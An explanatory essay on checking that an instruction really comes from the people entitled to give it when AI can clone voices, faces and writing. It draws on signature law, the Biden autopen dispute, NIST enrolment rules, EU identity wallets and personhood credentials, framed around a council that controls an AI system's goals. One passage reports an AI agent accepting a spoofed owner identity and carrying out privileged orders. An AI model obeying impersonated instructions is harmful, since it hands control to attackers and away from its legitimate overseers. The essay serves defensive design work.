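# How to tell whether an instruction really comes from the people entitled to give it, when AI can forge identity

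## What must be true for an instruction to count as someone's own

Many decisions take effect only when particular people make them. A bank releases money when the account holder orders it, a will binds when the person making it has signed it before witnesses, and a company changes its bylaws when its directors vote to. Whoever carries out such a decision has to work out whether it came from the people entitled to make it. A known voice, a familiar face or a handwritten name used to be good evidence, and organisations added credentials, such as passports, keys and passcodes, which people present to show who they are or what they may do. But AI software can now copy voices and faces cheaply, and AI agents (programs that take actions such as sending mail or making payments) often work with a person's own credentials, so a signature, a vote or a spoken order no longer shows by itself who made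 it.

Suppose an AI system's standing goals may change only if three of five named council members sign an order. The five are the sanctioned humans, the people a rule names as entitled to give a certain instruction. An order arrives with three signatures, and an engineer or the system itself must decide whether to act on it.

The council is invented, but the problem is real. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It says Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, because people may imitate the company to manipulate the model.

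### The five links

Five conditions must all hold for the council's order to count.

| Link | What must be true | One way it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person who acted is the member named on the order | A fraudster rings the records office in a member's cloned voice, registers a new key in her name and signs with it |
| Authority | She is entitled to give this instruction now | Her term ended last week and nobody has updated the list |
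| Control | The act was hers, and not something done through her credentials without her | A program on her laptop signs with her real key while she sleeps |
| Content | She approved this text | Her screen shows one wording and the device signs another |
| Will | She acted informed and free | Someone has threatened her, or shown her a forged briefing |

Lawyers have long relied on signatures as evidence for about three of these conditions. Reed (2000), in *What is a Signature?*, traced how English courts moved from judging a signature by its form to judging it by its function. On his account, its main function is to give evidence of the signatory's identity, of an intention to sign, and of the adoption of the document's contents. That covers identity and content, and much of control. He treats validating official action as only a subsidiary function, and a signature gives little evidence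 of whether the signatory was free.

Authority is easy to overlook because an order can be entirely authentic and still be invalid. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, listed conditions for acts that people perform by speaking, such as marrying, betting or naming a ship. There must be an accepted procedure, the people must be the right ones for it, and they must carry it out correctly and completely. A passer-by who smashes the bottle on the hull and proclaims a name has not named the ship, even if nobody doubts who he is or what he said. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, give a more likely example, in which a finance director acts on a delegation that the company has since amended. (They are executives of ChainIT, which offers a system to close this gap, so their examples are more reliable than their estimate of its urgency.) Askell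 and colleagues hold that if a group within Anthropic bypasses the company's official decision process, its instructions to Claude are no longer legitimate. By the same reasoning, three real council members who skip the council's procedure have not given the council's order.

The will link can hold even when the person who signs an order has private doubts. Austin separated misfires, where the act is void, from abuses, where the act is hollow but still performed. Someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised, and a council member who signs with doubts has still signed. Otherwise, anyone could escape an order afterwards by reporting an inner reservation. Austin treated duress and mistake separately, remarking that such acts may be void or merely voidable. The difference matters in practice to the council. A void order never had any effect, but a voidable one stands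 until somebody undoes it, and by then the AI system may have spent a month acting on its new goals.

### Forged, borrowed and induced acts

The word "impersonation" tends to cover three failures that need different remedies, though the signature on the order may be identical in all three. In a forged act, someone else gives the instruction using a copied voice, a counterfeit credential or a stolen key. In a borrowed act, an agent, such as a secretary with a signature stamp or an AI program logged in to the person's account, gives the instruction with credentials the person let it use. In an induced act, the person gives the instruction herself, but somebody has deceived or pressured her.

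Security specialists draw the lines a little differently. *Beyond Deepfakes* (Theimer, 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, separates identity spoofing, in which an attacker poses as someone, from identity abuse, in which an attacker misuses an existing identity, for example through a stolen password. That grouping suits people who defend computer systems, since a stolen credential works the same way as a lent one. For attribution, which means treating an act as the act of a particular person, the difference between theft and lending matters a great deal, because the member who lent her key made a choice, and the council may decide to hold her to it.

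Whether a borrowed act counts as one's own therefore depends on the rule, which varies between legislatures. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*, an electronic signature counts as someone's own if that person's act produced it. The Arizona Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* is worded nearly the same way but adds the act of "the person's electronic agent". Arizona therefore expressly covers a signature made by a person's program, while on the wording of the Massachusetts section alone, somebody would have to argue that what the program did was the person's act. Both provisions let people prove the act in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works. Passing the procedure is therefore evidence that the act was the person's, but other evidence can outweigh it.

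Stricter identity checks help against forgery, and making the borrower visible helps against borrowing. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) observes that AI agents often act indistinguishably from their users, which leaves nobody clearly accountable. He recommends that agents prove what their user has delegated to them while remaining identifiable as separate from the user. Neither measure helps against an induced act, because the right person really is present. Theimer notes that no deepfake detector can tell whether a real executive is acting under coercion.

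AI has made all three easier. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how a caller can clone a voice from a small audio sample and ring a relative with an invented emergency. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that his company began in 2022 by analysing files and then met attackers who impersonated people live on video calls. AI can imitate writing style too. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a chat program from ten years of one author's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author over the program in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that chance could explain. The study imitated only one person, and the game steered players away from questions about shared memories, which a suspicious friend could ask.

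An attacker can use a cloned voice to forge an act or to induce one. In a forged act, the attacker poses as a council member to the records office. In an induced act, the attacker poses as a trusted colleague to the council member, who then signs something she would otherwise have refused. Her signature will pass every check of her key and her face.

Standards bodies have started to address forgery. According to NIST's *Let's Get Digital! Updated Digital Identity Guidelines Are Here*, the US standards agency has added controls against forged media and against injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false video or sound into a system in place of the real camera or microphone. Software now receives orders as well as giving them, and it can be deceived about who is giving the order. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent accepted a spoofed owner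 identity and carried out privileged orders.

### Three kinds of test

Cryptographic tests check for possession of a key. The member's device computes a number, the digital signature, from the text of the order and a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the number fits. If one character of the order changes, the check fails. A successful check is very strong evidence that the text which arrived is the text the device signed, but this is only half of the content link, because the check doesn't show that she read it. The identity link rests on enrolment, the earlier step at which somebody tied the key to her. The control link rests on sole control, the condition that only she can use the key. Anyone who relies on the test is therefore assuming that she neither loses the key nor lends it, and that she looks at the order before signing. Somebody can also attach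 a role to the key, but then the record of the role has to be current. The signature gives no evidence of will. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI agents, where authentication establishes who is communicating, but not what that party will do next or whether it will stay within its mandate.

Procedural tests are prescribed steps, such as having a clerk check the list of current members, having a member read the order aloud before witnesses, requiring approval from a second person in another office, and waiting two days before anything takes effect. They are the natural way to test authority, since a clerk can look up who holds office, and they also partly test each of the other links. Witnesses who know the member can vouch for her and watch her sign. Reading aloud may expose a swapped text, and a delay with a private conversation gives a member a chance to say she is frightened.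 For payments, Theimer likewise advises that a request made on a video call should still go through an independently authenticated workflow, and never through a phone number or link that the caller supplied. These tests assume that the approvers are distinct people who judge for themselves, that the witnesses are honest, and that no single deception can reach them all. If one forged briefing persuades three members, their three signatures are little better evidence than one, a problem engineers call common-cause failure.

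Presence-based tests establish that a living body is here now, whether through a camera that looks for signs of life or through people in a room. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) describes a pure version, the pseudonym party. Organisers close the doors at a deadline, scan one code from each person who leaves the room, and publish the list, whose length anyone present can compare with the headcount. Each attendee goes home with one digital token for voting, and nobody has to give a name. Presence alone therefore doesn't establish identity or authority. To establish identity, somebody must also compare the body with a record. Presence is better evidence of control, because a person who signs by hand in front of others has plainly done it herself. It can also help establish will, and Ford adds a moment of enforced privacy at the event to counter coercion and vote-buying.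 He acknowledges that the method assumes that real people, "at present", have one body each, which can be in only one place at a time. In *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2020), he doubts how long people can safely vouch for each other's humanness by video call, since software can already synthesise a convincing human. Once the attendee has left the building, her token is a credential like any other, and she can lose it, sell it or hand it over under threat.

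### Accepting a false order, refusing a true one

Any of these tests can accept a forged instruction or reject a genuine one. Most tests produce something like a score, such as how closely a face matches or how many approvals have come in, and someone chooses the score required for acceptance. Because some forgeries score higher than some genuine instructions, raising that threshold stops more forgeries but also rejects more genuine instructions.

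Suppose that each check of a council member's signature accepts a forgery one time in ten and rejects a genuine signature one time in ten, and that these errors are independent. An attacker forges all five signatures on a false order, and all five members sign a true order. If the rule requires *k* signatures to pass the check, the false order gets through with probability Σ C(5,*i*) · 0.1^*i* · 0.9^(5−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 5.

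| Valid signatures required | False order accepted | True order refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

One error shrinks as the other grows down the table. But the three-of-five rule also makes both errors less often than a single signature with a single check, which would err 10% of the time each way. Adding independent evidence can lower both errors at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. That gain depends entirely on the checks being independent. If one trick, such as a break-in at the records office, defeats all five checks together one time in ten, the false order gets through at least 10% of the time in every row.

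Better technology also eases the trade-off. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that a draft of the US guidelines lowered the maximum rate at which a biometric system may match the wrong person from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and attributed the change partly to improved technology.

Refusing genuine instructions harms people too, even though it can look like the safe error. Reed recounts an English case in which a testator altered his will, and he and the witnesses then traced over their old signatures with a dry pen. The court held the revised will invalid, apparently because the pen had left no mark, although all of them clearly meant to sign. Frequent refusals also make the check less effective. Farid told Scientific American that if a detector keeps calling real people fake, users will ignore it as they ignore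 car alarms. South expects people who face thousands of authorisation requests from AI agents to approve them by reflex. A strict check that staff have learned to click past may let through more false instructions than a looser one they take seriously.

The right balance depends on what the instruction would do. Askell and colleagues want Claude to apply more caution to instructions that unlock behaviour than to instructions that restrict it. If an unverified message tells the model to stop cursing, it can comply, because it would do so whoever asked. They also regard a pause as rarely harmful. A council that followed this approach would require little proof for an order to stop the system and strong proof for an order to change its goals. But this would make a stop order easy to forge, and if a hospital or a power grid depends on the system, a false stop can do as much damage as a false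 change of goals.

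## Deciding in advance which acts count as authorization

People can tell that a check has accepted a false order only if they already know what makes an order valid. Suppose three council members reply "fine by me" to an email about new goals for the AI system. The replies are authentic, all three members are in office, and nobody has pressured them. One engineer takes the replies as an order, and another takes them as comments on a draft. Checking faces or keys won't help, because the engineers agree about who wrote the replies. They disagree about whether the replies count as authorization, and only a rule made beforehand can settle that.

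The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same problem for whole legal systems in *The Concept of Law* (1961). People who share only rules of conduct have no way to settle doubts about what those rules are. Hart's remedy was a "rule of recognition", the shared rule by which officials tell valid law from invalid. In Britain, for example, officials treat what the monarch in Parliament enacts as law, so a judge can check whether Parliament passed a statute without asking whether it is wise. The rule of recognition exists because officials use it and criticise colleagues who don't, and no higher rule makes it valid.

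A company can therefore have one rule on paper and another in use. Its handbook may require three signatures, but if its engineers routinely change the system after a message in a chat channel, a chat message authorises changes there. An attacker then needs to forge only that message. Hart also thought a legal system needs rules for changing its rules and for deciding disputes, and the council needs both. An attacker who can't forge three signatures may find it easier to get the clause amended or a friend added to the list of members.

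Rules about form can seem pedantic when nobody doubts where a document came from. In October 2026 a federal judge ridiculed Justice Department lawyers for filing an unsigned complaint against former FBI agents (Kalmbacher, 2026, *Judge ridicules DOJ lawyers for unsigned complaint*). They had filed the document, but nobody had taken responsibility for it by signing. Other rules allow for a missing signature. Reed cites English regulations on local authority borrowing, under which a registrar may ignore an unsigned transfer unless somebody produces evidence that the owner intended it. A fallback like this helps people who make honest mistakes, but it makes the rule harder to apply.

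### What a signature is evidence of

English courts accept almost any kind of mark as a signature if it provides evidence of the signer's identity, intention to sign and adoption of the contents. Reed illustrates each requirement with cases in which the evidence was insufficient or came from an unexpected source.

The danger in checking identity is mistaking a device for its user. A judge once suggested, without having to decide the point, that a telex sender's "answerback", the code the machine sends to identify itself, could be a signature. Reed objects that the code identifies only the machine, and that anyone can program a machine to send a false one. A log entry showing that an order came from a member's laptop has the same weakness.

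Knowing who wrote a document doesn't establish that the writer intended to sign it. In *Selby v. Selby*, a letter ended with the words "the most affectionate of mothers". The writer's identity was clear, but the court held that she hadn't signed it. In *Pryor v. Pryor*, a woman who was supposed to witness a will wrote her husband's name. The court didn't accept it as her signature because she meant it to look like his.

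Adoption means that the person approves the text and takes it as her own. In *Goodman v. Eban*, a solicitor had put the firm's name on a letter with a rubber stamp, and the Court of Appeal found adoption by two to one because the solicitor had applied the stamp to authenticate the letter. Receiving a text is not adoption. The judge in the telex case thought the receiving machine's answerback would not be a signature, because it conveyed no approval. By the same reasoning, a record that a council member opened the order and scrolled to the end is not approval.

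Whether an instruction is authorized usually doesn't depend on who drafted it. A president signs bills that Congress wrote, and a company director signs contracts that lawyers wrote. If three council members adopt an order that an AI system drafted, it is their order, even if a detector correctly identifies the prose as machine-written. Likewise, a text in a member's own style is only a draft until she approves it. Rules can make authorship matter when there is a reason to. Many US states accept a will without witnesses only if the important parts are in the testator's own handwriting, which makes up for some of the missing evidence. Otherwise, the drafter matters mainly because a drafter can mislead the person who signs.

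### Signing by another hand

In 2005 the White House asked whether a president who had decided to approve a bill could have a subordinate put his signature on it, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered yes in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005).

Its argument starts from the Constitution, under which a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". The Office took "sign" in the sense that lawyers gave it when the Constitution was written. Courts had long held that people could sign by someone else's hand. In 1701 an English chief justice ruled that if a man authorises another to write his name on a bill of exchange, it is the same as if he had done it himself. In an even older case, from 1632, one officer's seal could stand for a whole group of forest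 officials, provided that they all agreed. (A council that wants three separate acts had better say so.)

The Office then traced how government lawyers had applied this principle to public officials. In 1824 a Treasury Secretary was too ill to write but could still see what was in front of him. Attorney General Wirt advised that he could use a stamp if he kept it in his own possession and either applied it himself or had someone apply it in his presence. Wirt conceded that a stamp might be easier to forge than handwriting, but left it to the legislature to ban stamps for that reason. A 1917 opinion no longer required the official to be present. He could have his signature engraved on farm loan bonds elsewhere, so long as he identified the bonds and the signature remained his "conscious and deliberate act". Later advice relied on records instead of presence. In 1926 another government lawyer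 insisted that the record should show that each postmaster was the president's own choice. In 1954 an official advised the president to sign a memorandum naming everyone whose commission was to carry the facsimile of his signature.

The 2005 opinion accepted that only the president may decide to approve a bill. An attorney general had compared that decision in 1855 to a senator's vote. The opinion allows someone else to perform only the clerical act of affixing the signature, under a specific authorisation.

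The argument is weakest where it relies on the old cases, which mostly concerned private people who were free to let an agent decide as well as sign. The Office reasoned that someone who can delegate both tasks can delegate signing alone, but a president can't delegate the decision. The opinions about officials who had to decide personally, such as the one on postmasters, support the conclusion better. The practice has continued anyway. *What Does "Sign" Mean?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cited the opinion when President Obama, who was abroad, planned to have his signature affixed to a bill.

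### The dispute over President Biden's autopen

In June 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether the Biden administration had used an autopen to sign important documents such as pardons, according to CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*. That December he declared documents with autopen signatures "null, void, and of no further force or effect", as quoted in an article that Hands Off Cain, a group campaigning against the death penalty, reposted under the title *USA*.

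Under the 2005 reasoning, the use of a machine doesn't decide whether a signature is valid, and it matters even less for pardons than for bills because the Constitution's pardon clause doesn't mention a signature. The critics' more serious arguments concern the decision itself. One is that Biden's aides may have acted alone. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides* (2026) reports that the inquiry examined whether they had used the device without his full knowledge or authorisation as his abilities declined. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee argued in October 2025 that decisions should be void if no record of his approval was made at the time.

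The other argument is that Biden delegated too much, even if he knew everything. In January 2025 he commuted the sentences of about 2,500 federal inmates in one day. The Blaze's hostile opinion piece *Biden freed killers with a pen he didn't even hold* cites Biden's acknowledgement that he set "broad categories" while staff picked names, and argues that only a president may grant clemency. Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, reported on emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct the grants.

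Biden has said that he made the decisions himself, including those on pardons. His defenders can also argue that presidents have long pardoned people by category, as President Carter did in 1977 when he pardoned Vietnam draft evaders without listing them all. But Carter's proclamation covered anyone who fitted its description, so his staff didn't have to choose whom to pardon. Biden's staff were doing clerical work if his criteria were so exact that any two clerks would have produced the same list, but they were making the decisions if they had to judge who deserved mercy. For pardons of named individuals, such as Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease scientist, the only question is whether Biden decided to pardon that person.

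In March 2026 CBS News reported that prosecutors had dropped the criminal inquiry because they never found a legal basis for it. The next day the Justice Department indicated that it was still looking into the matter, according to Oliver (2026) in *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use*. Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question from whether the pardons are valid. The government seemed to be treating at least some of the commutations as effective. The Associated Press' *Trump administration can't move former death row inmates to Supermax prison* (2026) describes a court dispute over which prison should hold 20 of the prisoners whose death sentences Biden had commuted.

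Politicians were still divided over the pardons that summer. In June James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, suggested declaring them "null and void" (Raw Story, *James Comer mocked over call to invalidate Biden pardons on Fox News*, 2026). In July Trump said of Fauci, "he was pardoned by Biden and I respect that", though he mentioned the autopen as the one possible doubt (Bryant, *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon*, 2026). Fauci had just invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 100 times at a Senate hearing. A former prosecutor who supports Trump argued that the campaign to void the pardons had made this possible (Raw Story, *Trump crippled GOP's Fauci hearing with 'baseless' voiding of Biden pardons*, 2026). A person with a secure pardon has less to fear from answering questions than one whose pardon officials keep calling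 void. Doubt about an authorisation can change what people do even if no court rules on it. A signed list of names, like the one suggested in 1954, would have removed much of this doubt with little effort.

### An open test and a graded one

Legislators who write rules for electronic signatures can let courts consider any evidence or specify in advance what a strong signature needs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted, takes the first approach. It defines an electronic signature as any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign (reproduced in *Tangled in the Threads*, 2000). Section 9, the model for the Massachusetts and Arizona provisions, attributes a signature to a person if it was that person's act, and it allows any kind of proof. Under the official comment, the acts of a person's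 human and electronic agents count as the person's own, so an assistant who types her employer's name with permission has signed for the employer.

Under an open test, even very informal acts can count as authorization. A 2008 post on the blog Financial Cryptography describes an Australian case, under a different statute, in which a separation agreement arrived in an email that ended "Regards, Angus". The judge accepted the typed name as a signature because it identified Angus and indicated his approval, and because the method was reliable enough for the purpose. But under such a test, nobody can be sure before a dispute whether an act counts.

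The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 sorts electronic signatures into grades. Under Article 25, courts may not reject a signature merely because it is electronic or falls short of the top grade, so a typed name can still be evidence. Article 26 sets four conditions for an "advanced" signature.

- It has a unique link to the signatory.
- It can identify the signatory.
- The signatory makes it with signing data that she can, with a high level of confidence, use under her sole control.
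- Its link to the signed data makes any later change detectable.

A "qualified" signature is an advanced signature made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider. Article 25 gives it the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

The European design suits the council's orders better because a clerk can check the grade of a signature before acting. But if a member gives her assistant her signing device and passcode, the assistant can produce a signature that looks fully qualified, and nothing in the file would show that the condition about sole control has failed. The open test would let the council hear about the assistant, though perhaps only after the system's goals had changed. The council can combine the two approaches by requiring a high grade of signature before anyone acts and still allowing other evidence afterwards.

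### When the signer denies signing

In a dispute over a handwritten signature, the person relying on it must first show that it resembles the alleged signer's usual one. Under English law, Reed explains, the alleged signer must then prove forgery. He expects evidence about a person's encryption keys to have the same effect. Section 9 of the American model law also requires the party relying on a signature to show that it was the other person's act. The eIDAS regulation leaves most of these questions of proof to national law. Germany's code of civil procedure, for instance, treats a verified qualified signature as apparently genuine unless facts raise serious doubt.

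Shifting the burden in this way makes sense only if imitation is difficult. English judges understood this in the 1750s, when they said that a seal should no longer be enough for a will. One reason they gave, in a passage that Reed quotes, was that "common seals are alike". A recording that sounds like a council member was once a fair reason to ask her to explain herself. Now that software can clone her voice, a likeness alone shouldn't shift the burden to her. A valid digital signature is much harder to imitate, but it shows only that somebody used her key, so that use is all she should have to explain. She might do so by showing that someone had stolen her laptop.

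Fakes also make it easier for people to deny what they really signed or said. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend", because liars can more easily dismiss a real recording once the public knows that recordings can be faked. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers wouldn't confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about its driver-assistance system were genuine, noting that he is often a target of deepfakes. The judge objected that this would let famous people say what they liked in public and avoid responsibility for it. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on the effect with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal story fake kept more support when the evidence was text, but gained little when it was video. The video result is somewhat reassuring,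 though the participants answered before convincing fake video was common.

Invented numbers show how the liar's dividend arises. Suppose 200,000 signatures have passed the checks and one in 1,000 is a forgery. The victims of those 200 forgeries all deny signing. One in 200 of the genuine signers also denies it, which adds 999 false denials. A denial is then true about one time in six. If forgery becomes ten times as common and nothing else changes, there are 2,000 true denials and 990 false ones, so a denial is true about two times in three. Liars become four times as believable without doing anything new. But if false denials also become ten times as common, because people notice that they work, a denial is again true only about one time in six, and 2,000 honest victims face that disbelief instead of 200.

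So the council must decide disputed orders using evidence from the time of signing, not by how sincere a member sounds. That evidence must be hard to forge and hard for a liar to explain away.

### Three drafts of the council's clause

A first attempt might read as follows.

> The system's standing goals may change only with the approval of three council members.

Under this draft, a forged order is invalid because the members haven't approved it, but an engineer who receives one can't tell that it's forged. If an assistant signs with a member's key because she once told him to "deal with council business", the engineer can't tell whether that was approval. A member who regrets a genuine order can also claim that she only liked the idea in principle. Because the clause doesn't define what counts as approval or who has to prove it, these disputes may be decided by who argues best.

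The second draft is easy to check.

> An order to change the standing goals takes effect when it carries valid digital signatures from the registered keys of three of the five named members.

This draft stops a forger who has only cloned voices or copied handwriting. But a forger who has stolen three keys can issue a valid order, because the clause concerns keys and not the people who hold them. The assistant's signature counts for the same reason, even if the member never saw the text. The first draft left every order open to argument, but under this one a later denial makes no difference. That defeats members who lie about having signed, but it also leaves a member whose key was stolen with no remedy.

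A third draft separates the decision from the evidence for it.

> An order to change the standing goals is valid only if three of the five people on the council register that day have each personally decided to approve its exact text. Each records her decision by signing that text with her own registered key in front of the clerk, who logs it. Nobody may decide for her, but if she cannot work the key, she may direct someone to do it while she watches. Each signature counts for one member only. The clerk notifies all five members through a separate channel. The order takes effect after two days, and until then any signer may withdraw without giving a reason. After that, the signature and the log count as proof of a signer's decision unless she produces evidence, beyond her own denial, that she did not make it. An independent panel decides and may suspend the order meanwhile. Changing this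 clause or the register takes at least the same steps.

A thief with stolen keys now can't get past the clerk, because no member has appeared at the desk. If the thief also fools or bribes the clerk, the real members get a notice about an order they never signed and have two days to stop it. A member who misses the notice can still show the panel that she didn't sign, for example by proving that she was on a plane at the time.

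The assistant's signature doesn't count, even if the member decided on the text and telephoned him to sign it. This is stricter than the rule for presidents, under which a specific authorisation can replace presence, and it can exclude members from a decision. Wirt allowed the Treasury Secretary to use a stamp partly so that the public wouldn't lose an able officer because of a disabled hand. The council's clause lets a disabled member direct another person's hand, but a member who is far away has to travel or miss the decision. That seems reasonable for a rare and serious order, but it would be a poor rule for daily business.

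Suppose a member signs a genuine order, the public is outraged, and she wants to disown it. For the first two days she can withdraw it without having to lie. After that, she has to explain away a signature, a log entry, a notice she didn't answer and a clerk who remembers her. The same rule will sometimes be unjust. If a forger steals a member's key with a bribed clerk's help and she has no alibi, she may lose before the panel. The council could protect her by accepting her denial alone, but then any member could undo any order at any time.

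## Tying a credential to the right person

The council's third draft relies on a register that lists each member's key. If someone entered the wrong key for a member at enrolment last spring, every check of that entry since then has used the wrong key.

Suppose an impostor visits the records office before a newly appointed member does, carrying a forged passport with the member's name and the impostor's photograph. The office scans the impostor's face, issues a signing device, and records both under the member's name. From then on, the impostor passes every face check and produces valid signatures. When the real member arrives a week later, the system rejects her. More accurate face-matching software would not fix this, because it would still compare her face with the impostor's.

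### From a document to a credential

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) is the current US standard for enrolment. Its chapter *Identity Proofing Overview* sets out the usual order of steps.

1. The organisation collects evidence, such as a driving licence, and enough details to single out one person in the population it serves.
2. It validates the evidence, which means checking that the document is genuine and that the details agree with the issuer's records or another reliable source.
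3. It verifies that the applicant is the document's rightful owner, for example by comparing her face with the photograph.
4. It opens an account, ties a credential to it and sends a notice to an address it has validated.

A thief with someone else's genuine licence gets through the second step and should fail at the third. If a forger puts his own photograph on a false licence, his face matches the picture, so only the second step can catch him. At that step, the standard allows software that inspects images of documents to accept up to one forgery in ten. Checking the details against official records may not catch him either, if he has copied a real person's name and licence number. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) noted in *Personhood credentials* that the American service for checking licences this way did not compare the photographs.

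The issuer's digital signature makes a passport chip much harder to forge, because the signature no longer matches the chip's data if a forger swaps the photograph. But if the passport office enrolled an impostor, everyone who reads the chip will find a valid signature on the false identity.

NIST doesn't allow organisations to verify applicants by asking for personal details such as a mother's maiden name, which strangers can often buy or look up. The notice in the fourth step is more useful. It must name the service, give the date and explain how to object, so it may be the real person's first chance to learn that somebody has enrolled in her name. The records office should therefore send it only to an address it had for the member before the application.

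### What the highest level requires

NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* gives the rules for each of the standard's three levels of assurance. It grades documents as fair, strong or superior, according to how carefully the issuer checked the holder's identity and how well others can check the document.

| Level | Documents | Where enrolment can happen | How the organisation ties the applicant to them |
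|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of any grade | Online or on site, with or without staff | Often just a code sent to a validated address |
| 2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Online or on site, with or without staff | A face comparison, a posted code or a login to an existing account, depending on the document |
| 3 | Same as level 2 | On site only, with a trained agent attending | A comparison with the strongest document, plus a biometric sample that the organisation keeps |

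Levels 2 and 3 require the same documents. Level 3, the highest, is stronger because the applicant has to appear at a place the organisation controls, and the organisation keeps a sample of her face, fingerprints or another bodily feature. The agent must look for putty or glue on her face or fingers and make sure the sample comes from her. The organisation must also hand over or register her first credential on site. If it does so on another day, it has to take a new sample and compare it with the old one, so that one person can't pass the checks and another collect the credential.

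The agent may supervise by video, provided that the agent watches the whole session and the applicant uses a kiosk that the organisation owns and protects from tampering. A video call to the applicant's own laptop doesn't qualify, because she controls its camera and software.

Level 3 also gives some evidence that the person is acting willingly, since the agent must be able to recognise signs of coercion and report a suspicion discreetly. Level 2 gives weaker evidence of this. NIST acknowledges that a code sent by post can be intercepted by relatives and close associates, who are often best placed to pressure someone or act in their name. The council has only five members, who rarely change, so level 3 is practical for all of them.

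A public service can't be as strict without excluding people. At the two lower levels, NIST wants organisations to offer trained referees who can help applicants without the usual documents, including homeless people and victims of identity theft. Face matching also rejects some genuine applicants. The standard allows it to reject one in 100, which would be 200,000 people in a population of 20 million.

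### Forged faces during enrolment

Enrolment is a particularly good moment for an attacker to use a deepfake, because the organisation may have no earlier recording of the person to compare it with. NIST considers every kind of remote enrolment vulnerable in some way to injected or forged media. Organisations that enrol people remotely must look for signs that the video comes from something other than a real camera, such as software that imitates one. They must also analyse the images for traces of manipulation and test their detection software on known forgeries. In a live session, staff must ask the applicant to do unpredictable things, such as passing an object in front of her face.

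These measures make an attack harder, but NIST acknowledges that liveness checks and live capture of documents can't handle every case. Tests on known forgeries are also a poor guide to how well the software will handle next year's tools. Enrolling the council's members on site is safer because it avoids the problem.

Switzerland has delayed its national electronic identity because of recent developments in AI, putting security ahead of the original launch date, according to the government's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* reports that the extra work includes making online issuance more secure and improving deepfake detection. The government still expects the supporting infrastructure to start in the first half of 2027.

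### The European identity wallets

If a government enrols people carefully once, banks and other organisations can rely on that enrolment. The European Union plans to do this with digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold digital versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licences. A regulation that took effect in May 2024 requires every member state to offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, as the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted* explains.

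Most EU countries will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet. In December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would be on time (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). The Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets. Germany approved the legal basis for its wallet only in October (Burt, *Germany approves digital ID law with biometrics opt-out for EUDI Wallet*, 2026). It plans to launch the wallet on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026).

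A wallet would let the council check a new member's identity against a state register without inspecting a plastic card. But a mistaken enrolment would do more damage, because an impostor with a wallet in someone else's name could use it wherever organisations accept wallets. Digital rights groups quoted in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) also warn that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track.

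### Proving only that someone is a person

Many services don't need to know who somebody is. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet regulation in 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million. The agency needed to know how many different people had written to it, and it could have learned that without identifying them.

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for such cases. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer, and it reveals nothing else about her. The issuer might be a government that gives one to everybody with a tax number, or a private body that checks people another way. The proposal requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace how she uses it, even if the issuer and the services she visits share their records.

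These requirements seem to conflict, since a forum can't limit people to one account each unless it recognises them when they return. Cryptographers solve this with a separate pseudonym for each service. In one common construction, the holder's phone chooses a secret number *s*. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and signs *s* without seeing it. To join a forum, the phone computes the pseudonym

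*P* = H(*s*, forum name),

where H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that *P* was computed from some secret signed by the issuer, without showing which one. If she tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same *P* and the forum refuses. A dating site gets a different number, and the two services can't tell that both numbers belong to her. A service that wants to allow three unconnected accounts per person can add a counter from 1 to 3 to the calculation.

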